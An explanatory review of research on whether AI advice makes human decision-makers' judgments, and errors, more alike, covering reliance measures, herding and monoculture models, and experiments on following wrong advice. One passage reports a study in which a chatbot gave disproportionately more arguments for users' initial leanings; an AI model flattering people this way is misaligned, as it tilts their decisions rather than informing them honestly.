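# Does AI advice make human judgments alike when people keep the final decision?

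## What the question means and how an answer is measured

Advisory AI is software that gives a recommendation, a score or an argument to a person, who then makes the decision. For example, suppose a bank has a hundred loan officers. Each officer reads an application, sees the same model's recommendation to approve or refuse it, and may overrule that recommendation. The officers decide every loan, but they may be making a hundred separate judgments or mostly repeating the model's. The bank's written procedures would look the same in either case.

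The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) uses the term in this sense and excludes systems that act on their own and systems that act unless a human overseer stops them. "Human in the loop" is a broader term for any arrangement in which a person must approve, or can change, what a system proposes.

Institutions have understandable reasons to give a person the last word. A loan officer can catch a bad recommendation, may know something about the applicant that the model's data lack, and is responsible if the loan goes wrong. Some laws require a person in that role. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, Andy Burnham appealed to other nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was talking about frontier models that might soon improve themselves without human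 direction, but the intuition is much the same for loan software. Even the best-known critics of erratic human judgment, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, want people to keep ultimate control, as Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) note in *(De)Noise*.

The intuition assumes that the officers' errors are independent. An officer protects the bank from the model's mistakes only by spotting them, and a hundred officers give the bank a hundred chances to spot a mistake only if they do not all miss the same ones.

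### Following, overrelying, agreeing, erring together

An officer follows advice when the recommendation changes the officer's decision, which is neither good nor bad in itself. Overreliance is the fault of accepting wrong advice when the officer would have done better alone, and underreliance is the fault of rejecting correct advice that would have improved the decision. These terms all describe one person and one adviser.

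Homogenisation means that different people's judgments on the same kind of case become more alike. Error correlation is the degree to which those people are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction.

People often conflate following advice, overrelying on it, herding and deciding alike, but inferring one from another is unreliable. Officers can follow advice and still decide differently if each accepts the recommendation on different applications. They can also overrely on advice without making the same mistakes, if each accepts a different bad recommendation. They can decide alike without an adviser because the cases are easy or because they took the same training course. They can also decide alike because they herd, meaning that they follow a common signal or one another's choices instead of their own information, or because they are all correct.

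Suppose five officers judge four applications, each with a correct answer (approve or refuse).

| | Judging alone | All follow advice that is right on every case | All follow advice that is wrong on case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | wrong on case 1 | no errors | wrong on case 4 |
| Officer B | wrong on case 2 | no errors | wrong on case 4 |
| Officer C | wrong on case 3 | no errors | wrong on case 4 |
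| Officer D | wrong on case 4 | no errors | wrong on case 4 |
| Officer E | wrong on case 1 | no errors | wrong on case 4 |
| Average accuracy of an officer | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| How often two officers agree | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Cases the majority gets right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Working alone, each officer makes one mistake, but the mistakes are scattered enough that the majority is right every time. Sound advice produces full agreement by removing the mistakes. The flawed advice also produces full agreement, but every officer now gets case 4 wrong, so the majority does too. The average officer is still as accurate as before. A bank that tracked only agreement could not tell sound advice from flawed advice, and tracking only its officers' average accuracy would not distinguish flawed advice from no advice.

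Some real convergence looks benign. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, asked which way they were leaning, and then let some of them chat with an AI before making the final choice. The chatbot's replies contained 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the chats brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, and convergence was larger where the chatbot gave more facts or a number near the correct one. So information probably caused much of the convergence. But many of the tasks have no correct answer, and for those nobody can tell how much of the convergence was toward the truth and how much was toward a shared error.

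### Weight on advice

Most experiments on advice use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. When the answers are numbers, researchers can compute how far the person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

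If an officer first puts the chance of default at 10%, the model's figure is 20%, and the officer settles on 14%, the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. Most advisers in those studies were not modern AI systems, but *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found a similar average weight, 0.38, for a forecasting recommendation from a company's AI.

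The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking in schizophrenia, dropped 2.33% of answers for that reason. Researchers usually score a move away from the advice as zero, and as Bailey and colleagues point out, this biases the average towards finding that people take advice.

Averaging the weights is a bigger problem here. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an older warning that a mean weight can hide a mixture of strategies. A mean of 0.4 could come from a hundred officers who each move 40% of the way to the model's figure, or from forty who adopt it and sixty who ignore it. If their first estimates scatter around the model's figure, the standard deviation falls by 40% in the first case and by about 23% in the second. The weight also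 doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

### Agreement rate

In a yes-or-no decision, a person can't move partway toward the AI's recommendation, so researchers count matches. They use two counts with similar names. Agreement with the AI is how often a person's final decision matches the recommendation. Agreement among people is how often two people decide the same case the same way. Only the second bears directly on homogenisation, and "agreement rate" refers to it from here on.

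Agreement with the AI is hard to interpret even as a measure of influence, because an officer who would have approved the loan anyway matches an "approve" recommendation without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only from cases where the person's first decision differed from the advice. Another measure is the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and objected that neither agreement nor switching shows whether the person was right to follow the AI. They also found that studies define overreliance differently. An officer who was already wrong and then sees equally wrong advice counts as overrelying under the older definition, but not under the stricter one, which excludes the case because the advice changed nothing.

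The common behavioural measures in that review compare a person's decision with the AI's advice, the correct answer, or the same person's first decision, but not with other people's decisions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also note that little earlier work had examined how algorithmic help affects consistency between people. The large literature on reliance therefore contains less evidence about homogenisation than one might expect from its size.

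Accurate people agree often, even when they work independently. Two officers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 for both right, plus 0.05 × 0.05 for both wrong). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses these numbers to argue that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy". If a tool makes everyone more accurate, the agreement rate will rise whether or not their errors become more alike.

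### Spread across people

For numerical judgments the natural measure is the standard deviation across people who judge the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the unwanted part of this variation noise, as opposed to bias, which is the average error. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their scheme to cancer treatment, gives the decomposition:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

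Level noise is a steady difference between people, as when one officer is stricter than another in all kinds of case. Pattern noise is a difference in how people judge particular kinds of case, as when one officer distrusts restaurants and another distrusts the self-employed. The distinction matters because advice could reduce either kind of noise without reducing the other. For example, a tool could make officers more similar in overall strictness while each remains suspicious of the same kinds of case as before.

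The spread of judgments doesn't show where they have gathered. Nora Demleitner, a law professor, complained to Law360 that the standard deviations in a report on American sentencing captured uniformity but not so much how long the sentences were. The result also depends on which judgments are compared. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the averages of two camps, which can shrink while people inside each camp stay as scattered as before.

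### Error correlation

To find out whether people are wrong together, a researcher has to know the correct answers and then allow for the agreement that accuracy produces by itself. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, set out a way to do this for comparing human and machine vision, and it works for any set of deciders. Score every decision as right or wrong. If two deciders have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, their scores will match by chance at the rate

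expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the observed match rate's excess over chance, as a share of the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of zero means that the errors overlap as much as chance would produce. For the five officers working alone, the expected rate is 0.625 and the observed rate is 0.55, so the average κ is −0.2, and their mistakes overlap slightly less than they would by chance. Under the flawed advice, κ is 1. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that if one decider copies another's result on some share of cases and otherwise errs independently at the same rate, κ equals that share.

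The same paper lists four limits of κ. It is undefined when there are no errors, as with the five officers under sound advice. When accuracies differ, the maximum κ is low. If one officer is right 90% of the time and another 60%, their κ cannot exceed about 0.29, however closely their mistakes overlap. Accurate officers also provide little evidence because they make few errors; two who are each right on 95 of 100 cases make ten errors between them. Finally, a right-or-wrong score ignores the direction of errors. This doesn't matter with two options, but when officers give estimates, one may be far too high and another far too low. The correlation between their signed errors is then the better measure.

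### Accuracy of the group

A researcher can also pool the judgments, by averaging estimates or taking a majority vote, and check the result against the truth. Pooling partly cancels independent errors but not shared ones, so this measure can reveal harm that does not show up in average individual accuracy. In the table, the number of correct pooled judgments drops from four to three, while the average officer's accuracy stays the same.

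The weakness of group accuracy as a measure is that often nobody pools the judgments. In the bank, one officer decides each application, so an applicant whom a strict officer turns down gets no benefit from a lenient colleague. Shared errors still matter there because a common blind spot can produce many loan losses at once, whereas scattered misjudgments produce fairly steady losses. Group accuracy can also rise because individuals improved, even as their remaining errors became more alike, so it is hard to interpret without individual accuracy and error correlation.

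### When less variation is a gain

Two judges given the same facts should not hand down different sentences, and a loan should not depend on which officer was free. Kahneman calls this kind of variation noise. It is easy to overlook because, as he explained in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, nobody can identify it in a single judgment, only in the statistics of many. Reducing noise is often the reason for buying an AI advice tool. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. The estimates of those who saw machine advice ended up both more accurate and more alike than those of people who only reviewed their answers one by one. That similarity should not count as a loss, but these results don't show whether the remaining errors fall on the same apartments.

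Variation in judgments is worth keeping when people bring different information, when someone will combine their judgments, or when a person who disagrees might be the first to notice that the model has failed. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that crowds of human scientists gained more from pooling their theories than equally large crowds of AI models did, because the human theories were more diverse. This finding supports the value of variety but doesn't show that AI advice reduces it.

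In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) challenge the argument about noticing failures. They defend algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, against most of the standard objections. They accept that a single algorithm can waste the information in a diverse set, but suggest that it may make discrimination easier to detect because every outcome traces back to one ranking. That seems right for an auditor who inspects the model, but a bank without such an auditor depends on an officer who looks at case 4 and disagrees.

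Most AI advice has only a short record, but credit ratings have guided investors for more than a century. These ratings are published grades in which agencies estimate how likely a borrower or security is to repay. They are a well-documented case of influential advice that nobody was formally obliged to believe.

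## What mathematical models of shared advice predict

When a hundred officers each take some of the same advice, they also take on some of the same error. A little algebra shows how much. Suppose the bank asks all of them to estimate one number, such as the loss to expect on a new kind of loan. Each officer forms an estimate and then sees the model's figure. With a weight on advice of w,

final judgment = w × advice + (1 − w) × own estimate

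and, because the two weights add up to one, the errors combine in the same way:

final error = w × (error of the advice) + (1 − w) × (own error)

Averaging shrinks only the second term, and only as far as the officers err independently. Write a for the typical size (the standard deviation) of the advice's error, s for that of an officer's own error, and n for the number of officers. If the officers' errors are unrelated to one another and to the advice's error,

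(one officer's error)² = w²a² + (1 − w)²s²

(error of the group's average)² = w²a² + (1 − w)²s²/n

If each officer has an error of 10, the advice has an error of 6, and officers give it a weight of 0.5, each officer's error falls to √(9 + 25), or about 5.8. But the error of the average of all hundred estimates rises from 1 (10/√100) to √(9 + 0.25), or about 3.

Each officer in this example would be most accurate individually with a weight of about 0.74 on the model's advice, which is more than they give it, so none of them is overrelying. The hundred-person average would be most accurate at a weight of about 0.03, and any weight above roughly 0.05 makes it less accurate than it would be with no advice. This conflict between individual and group accuracy depends on the size of the group. With the same numbers and a weight of 0.5, advice makes the average of a panel of eight or fewer more accurate,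 because so few people can't average away much of their own error.

Now suppose the officers were never independent. They took the same training course and read the same newspapers, so their errors have a common part of 5 and an individual part of about 8.7. Each officer is as inaccurate as before, since 5² + 8.7² is about 10², and the advice is also unchanged.

| | Independent officers, no advice | Independent officers, with advice | Officers who share a bias, no advice | Officers who share a bias, with advice |
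|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer's error | 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Correlation between two officers' errors | 0 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Error of the 100-person average | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

The error correlation rises in both cases. The advice makes the independent officers less accurate as a group, but it makes the officers with a shared bias more accurate because it dilutes an error that averaging their judgments cannot remove. Whether convergence does harm therefore depends on how independent people were beforehand.

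The second case also assumes that the advice's error is unrelated to the officers' bias, but a model trained on the officers' past decisions could easily have copied that bias. If the advice's error correlates with the officers' common error at about 0.69, the group's gain disappears. If the two coincide completely, the group's error rises to 5.5. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a modelling specification for organisations that mix people and AI agents, lists similar factors as important: capability, covariance, reliance and the rule for combining judgments.

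### When people can see earlier decisions

The officers described so far see the model's figure but not one another's answers. In an older family of models in economics, people have no adviser and decide in turn, after watching those ahead of them.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out the second person's own tip for B, and so picks A because of the initial 51%. The second person would have picked A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem.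 All hundred end up at A, although their combined information makes it almost certain that B is better.

They all reasoned correctly. The second person's choice made sense, but it left everyone behind worse off because it hid a tip from them. Banerjee shows that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often this goes wrong. In their simplest version, approving and refusing are equally likely to be right, and each person has a private signal that is right with probability p. In the example here, p is two in three, and the officers decide on the same application one after another.

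1. The first officer follows the signal.
2. If the second officer's signal agrees with that decision, the second officer makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and the second officer tosses a coin.
3. If the first two decisions match, the third officer copies them even with a contrary signal. The first decision reveals a signal, and the second more probably came from an agreeing signal than from a coin toss, so together they outweigh one signal the other way.
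4. If the first two decisions differ, they cancel out and the third officer is in the same position as the first.

After two officers, there is a 5/9 chance that both decided correctly, a 2/9 chance that both decided wrongly, and a 2/9 chance that they split and the process restarts. If this repeats until a pair agrees, the resulting cascade is correct 5/7 of the time and wrong 2/7 of the time. After ten officers, the chance that no cascade has started is about one in 1,800. The hundredth officer is therefore right about 71% of the time, only slightly more often than the 67% for an officer using a single signal. A majority vote of a hundred officers who decided separately would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

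Cascades are also fragile. A small piece of public news can overturn one, because everyone can work out that it may rest on two people's evidence. If later officers could see the earlier signals instead of only the decisions, enough contrary signals would correct a mistake.

People usually get AI advice directly, without watching what others decide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, describes AI as one authoritative source that many individuals consult privately. The arithmetic of cascades still applies. Suppose the model's recommendation is right four times in five. An officer whose own signal disagrees should still follow the model, because the odds that the model is right are four to one, while the odds for the officer's signal are two to one. All hundred officers then make the same decision, starting with the first. Each officer's accuracy rises from 67% to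 80%, but the accuracy of their majority falls from almost 100% to 80%.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* shows that when two people each make a decision, the public record of their final decisions may not reveal whether they copied or had made the same private error to begin with. Recording each person's first judgment, and when they saw the other's answer or the advice, makes it possible to tell.

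### Reasons to follow that have nothing to do with accuracy

In both the algebra and the cascades, people only want to be right. Officers may also want to agree with their colleagues, for example because the bank scores them on consistency. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled a motive of this kind in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each person in their model sees a public signal, which everyone shares, and a private one. Each wants to be close to the truth and also close to what everyone else does, with r (between 0 and 1) as the strength of the second wish. Precision means one divided by the squared error. In equilibrium,

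weight on the public signal = public precision / (public precision + (1 − r) × private precision)

When r is zero, this is the ordinary best weight for an individual, 0.74 with the bank's numbers. When r is 0.5, it rises to 0.85. The public signal gets extra weight because it carries information about the truth and also predicts what others will do, which a private signal does poorly. With independent officers, the extra weight raises each officer's error only slightly, from 5.1 to 5.3, but raises the error of the group's average from 4.4 to 5.1.

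Morris and Shin's best-known result is that making the public signal more precise can leave people further from the truth on average. The conditions are strict. People must want to match each other more than they want to be right (r above 0.5), and their private signals must be at least eight times as precise as the public one. An AI tool that is more accurate than the people it advises is far from meeting the second condition, so in this model a better tool still helps. The model also makes the more modest prediction that people who have a reason to agree will give shared advice more weight than its accuracy justifies.

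Concern about one's career can have a similar effect. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein considered managers who want their employer to think they are able. Some managers receive informative signals and others receive uninformative ones, and, as Banerjee notes in comparing this theory with his, the managers can't tell which kind they have. Able managers tend to receive the same signal, so agreement looks like a sign of ability. If a manager agrees with a colleague and both fail, the manager looks able but unlucky, while failing after disagreeing suggests an uninformative signal. The second manager to decide therefore ignores a contrary signal to protect their reputation. This herding can occur with only two people, whereas in Banerjee's model two people never herd inefficiently.

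A loan officer with a recommendation on the screen has much the same choice. An officer who overrules the model and is wrong takes the blame alone, but one who follows it into a mistake can put some of the blame on the model and share the rest with ninety-nine colleagues. If that matters to people, laboratory experiments in which nobody's career is at stake probably underestimate how much weight people give to advice at work.

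### Two firms and one algorithm

The economics of shared advice changes when deciders compete. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives the standard model of this competition, and much of the later literature on algorithmic monoculture builds on it. In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use either its own human evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. A randomly chosen firm goes first and hires the top person on its list. The other firm then hires the highest person on its own list who is still available.

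For example, suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each human evaluator ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The expected values of a firm's hire below come from the version of the model that uses the Mallows distribution, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it has in the wrong order.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
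|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 it would get if both used their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the value of the first hire rises from 7.14 to 7.36. But the firm that hires second has to take the next applicant on the algorithm's list, and nobody evaluates the remaining applicants afresh, so the value of the second hire falls from 5.27 to 5.00. This loss of 0.27 is larger than the first hire's gain of 0.22.

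Their general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top applicant, the first name on a list must still be better on average than the second. This gives the firm that chooses second a reason to want a ranking independent of its rival's. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since such a rival leaves better applicants behind. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though both would do better if they both kept their human evaluators. The proof raises the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or with human evaluators. At that point, two firms that both use the algorithm do exactly as well as a firm that keeps its human evaluators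 while its rival uses the algorithm. That firm does worse than it would if its rival also used human evaluators, because a rival with the algorithm takes better applicants. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, and each firm then strictly prefers to adopt it.

The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three applicants, the total is about 4% lower, and in one with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss in the table above is about half a percent. A loss occurs only when the algorithm is a little better than the humans; a much better algorithm helps. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another common way of modelling rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With fifteen applicants and one kind of noise, the firm going second can even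 prefer its rival's ranking to an equally accurate independent one.

Larger markets can widen the gap between independent and shared evaluation. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg modelled a market with many firms and many applicants. When firms evaluate applicants independently and the noise in their scores is well-behaved, jobs go almost entirely to the best applicants as the number of firms grows. Each applicant gets the same large number of chances at a high score, so luck evens out and hiring depends on true quality. Under a shared algorithm, each applicant gets only one score, so adding firms doesn't improve selection. But if evaluators occasionally make enormous errors, independent evaluation in a large market becomes no better than a lottery.

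Applicants' interests also differ from firms'. Peng and Garg found that a shared algorithm matches applicants, on average, to firms they like better, because those who score well do so everywhere and can choose among firms. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, found the same benefit when colleges' rankings are correlated, but also that the more closely colleges agree about one group of students, the more of that group end up without a place.

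### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a general version of the hiring model, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the worst outcome that self-interested choices can sustain. The ratio between these two values is called the price of anarchy. The bound holds for any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice.

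The argument compares the value of the people firms hire in equilibrium with the value of those they would hire in the best arrangement. If, in equilibrium, earlier firms hire people worth at least half of the best arrangement's value before the firms meant to hire them get their turn, then the equilibrium achieves at least half of that value. Otherwise, people worth more than half are still available when the firms meant to hire them choose, and each firm could hire its share by switching to the source it would use in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms' hires must together already be worth at least that much.

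An artificial example with only two good applicants comes arbitrarily close to this bound of losing half the value. One source always ranks the best applicant first but orders everyone else at random. Another reliably ranks both good applicants high enough for the firms to hire them. Every firm picks the first source, hoping to choose first and get the best applicant, so together they hire one good person instead of two.

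The theorem also assumes that for any two applicants, a source is at least as likely to rank them in the right order as in the wrong one. A source prejudiced against some group breaks this assumption, so the guarantee is weaker for biased advice, which is what people worry about most. If δ measures how badly the source violates the assumption, the bound rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.6 when δ is 0.2. Without any restriction on the sources, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

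In the basic model, a firm hires whoever tops its list. Robert Kleinberg and his co-authors also considered firms that may depart from their ranking, which is closer to taking advice. If nothing except the ranking distinguishes the applicants, a firm can't do better than to follow it. By this reasoning, a right to overrule the ranking helps only if the recruiter knows something that the ranking leaves out. An exception arises when many firms pursue the same top applicants. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Baek, Bastani and Chen found that firms do much better overall when they take this crowding into account than when they naively follow the shared recommendation.

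### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since written a defence, with Hedden, of what his 2021 paper warned about. They concede that independent algorithms do better than a single algorithm of the same quality, but they give three reasons to doubt that this is the relevant comparison.

The simplest objection is that the models assume independent errors, but people's errors aren't independent. Hiring managers at many firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. This is the case in the second pair of columns of the bank's table, applied to recruitment. The next objection is that a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm misses, so some firm will seek independent information where it is valuable. The bound of 2 partly supports this, though a firm with a cheap and adequate tool may not look very hard.

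The third reason is that a single algorithm can be an ensemble, a combination of many others. In the simulations, 1,000 candidates apply to firms that see noisy estimates of each candidate's value. Hiring was most accurate when all firms used the average of the separate estimates, slightly less accurate when each firm used its own, and least accurate when all firms shared a single estimate. The bank example shows why. If the figure on the screen were the average of the officers' own hundred independent estimates, its error would be 1. Every officer could adopt that figure, and they would agree completely without the group losing any accuracy.

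But someone has to collect the hundred estimates first, from people who haven't yet seen the advice. Hedden and Raghavan concede that asking every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. Training several models on the same data is an easier substitute, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that it has limits. Training another model can correct a mistake that comes from randomness in the training procedure, but usually not one that comes from the data. If a rare group of qualified applicants is missing from the shared data, every model may reject its members, and only more data helps. Researchers have to measure how far language models from different companies share their errors.

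Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection concerns exploration. An algorithm that always picks what looks best may never collect the data that would show it has underrated another option. They proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups who each learn only from their own experience identify the better of two options more often than one group that pools everything. An unlucky start can permanently put the whole pooled group off the better option, while separate groups are unlikely to all be unlucky. This problem can also be avoided if some people don't strictly follow the recommendation, because the system can learn enough from their deviations. This is a reason to let people overrule a model even if they are wrong to do so, but it applies only if they do overrule it and somebody records the results.

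### What reliance does over time

All of these models take the quality of human judgment and of the advice as given. Two models from 2026 let them change.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, suppose that people repeatedly update their beliefs by listening to their contacts and to an AI system that itself learns from what people believe:

new belief = (1 − β) × weighted average of contacts' beliefs + β × AI output

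new AI output = ρ × old AI output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

Here β corresponds to the weight on advice, and a low ρ means the system retrains quickly. People in this model end up with the same belief whether or not the AI exists, so good and bad outcomes differ in the learning gap rather than in homogenisation. The learning gap is the distance between the shared belief and the plain average of everyone's original information.

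The trouble comes from feedback. If a large group talks mainly among itself, its views already count for too much, and a quickly retrained system picks them up and repeats them to people as advice. The main result is that when retraining is too fast, no reasonable range of training weights improves learning across a broad class of social networks. When retraining is slow enough, such a range exists. Specialised systems that learn from the people who know a given topic improve learning, and replacing them with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. These results apply when the designer doesn't know the network. A designer who knew exactly who listens to whom might do well even with fast retraining.

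The other model concerns effort. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), people who learn something for their own decisions also add to a shared body of general knowledge. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of investing, which requires general knowledge of shares and bonds as well as facts about one's own income and appetite for risk. People usually acquire both together. When an AI gives good personal advice, they put less effort into learning, and the shared body of knowledge shrinks. If effort responds strongly enough and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge can eventually vanish even though the personal advice stays good. In this model, welfare is highest at some intermediate level of accuracy.

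*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the argument, explains that it produces two stable outcomes, one rich in knowledge and one poor, only if general and personal knowledge depend heavily on each other and effort falls sharply as AI improves. Neither condition has been established, so the collapse is best read as a possibility. A milder version would still matter for the bank, because officers who have worked with the same tool for years may form estimates of their own that are less accurate and more alike. Those estimates would then be less independent than the first calculation assumed.

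### The quantities that data must settle

The weight people put on advice is less certain than the averages near 0.4 suggest. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the estimated weight on advice from a company's AI rises from 0.38 to 0.65 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.79) when final forecasts are fitted as a mixture of first forecasts and advice. That increase would raise the group error of the hundred independent officers from 2.4 to 3.9, but that of the officers with a shared bias only from 3.9 to 4.3. Differences between officers' weights matter little, at least for the group's average. Fifty officers who adopt the advised figure and fifty who ignore it give almost the same group error as a hundred who move halfway to it.

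At a weight of 0.5, advice improves the hundred-person average only if the advice's error is less than about 1.7 times the error the average had without it. That allows an error of up to 8.8 for the officers with a shared bias, but only 1.7 for the independent ones. Showing that a model is more accurate than the typical officer therefore doesn't show that its advice would improve the average.

Whether the officers' errors are independent before they see the advice probably matters most. With advice of the quality assumed here and a weight of 0.5, the advice neither helps nor harms the group's average if those errors correlate at only about 0.11. Above that, it improves the average as well as the individual judgments. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which proposes a way to combine human and machine decisions, notes that real deciders often violate the assumption of independence. So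 the first case, in which errors are independent and advice makes the average worse, may be the less common one, though it could well apply where people hold different information or come from different backgrounds.

In the algebra, officers also give good and bad advice the same weight, whereas the usual argument for keeping a human in the loop is that people will give bad advice less weight. Suppose the independent officers could tell when the model's figure was off by more than its typical error of 6, and ignored it. If the advice's errors follow a bell curve, the error of the group's average would then be about 1.5 instead of 3. That is still worse than no advice, but most of the error added by the advice would be gone. How much harm shared advice does therefore depends partly on whether people can tell good advice from bad, which experiments on single decision-makers can test.

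## Experiments on whether a person follows AI advice

To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers need some idea of what those people would have decided without it. They usually use the judge-advisor design, in which participants give a judgment before and after the advice. The researchers know the correct answers and make sure that some of the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected a judgment before the advice.

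### Why researchers ask for a first judgment

On a yes-or-no decision, a person whose first judgment disagrees with the advice can switch or stay.

| First decision | Advice | Person switches | Person stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | correct reliance on the AI | underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | overreliance | correct self-reliance |

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, describes two rates that summarise this table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first row where the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the second row where the person stays. A loan officer who always follows the model scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. These scores are reversed for an officer who never follows it, and an officer who tosses a coin to decide whether to follow it scores 0.5 on both. The two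 rates add up to 1 for all three officers, so a sum well above 1 suggests that someone can tell good advice from bad.

When an officer approves a bad loan that the model recommended, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the officer's decision unless they recorded the officer's judgment before showing the advice. A control group judging the same applications alone would show how much the advice changed accuracy on average, but not which decisions it changed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers can also use that earlier judgment to calculate a benchmark, which is how well a person would have done by combining their own judgment with the advice in the best possible way.

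But asking people to decide first can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of the three experiments, the system's answer sometimes appeared alongside the photographs and sometimes only after a participant had made a decision that contradicted it. Participants followed the answer less often when it came after their decision, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones. The standard design may therefore understate how far people follow a tool that shows its recommendation from the start.

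### Following advice that is plainly wrong

A first judgment matters less when the task is so easy that almost nobody gets it wrong alone. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers classified simple images. The workers could do this perfectly without help, but many still followed an AI's wrong recommendations. The design borrowed from classic conformity research, in which people give an obviously wrong answer because others have given it. In an earlier version with three studies and 1,085 workers, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), workers followed wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Workers also followed wrong recommendations more often when they came from an algorithm than when identical ones came from people.

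Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system over contrary information. The usual explanations are that people think the system is more accurate than they are or want to save effort. Liel and Zalmanson also proposed a social motive, and found that discomfort at disagreeing with the AI accounted statistically for part of the effect. This kind of evidence can't fully separate discomfort from doubt, since a worker who suspects the AI is right will also feel uneasy about contradicting it. If discomfort is a separate motive, it resembles the wish to agree with other people in Morris and Shin's model, with the AI in their place.

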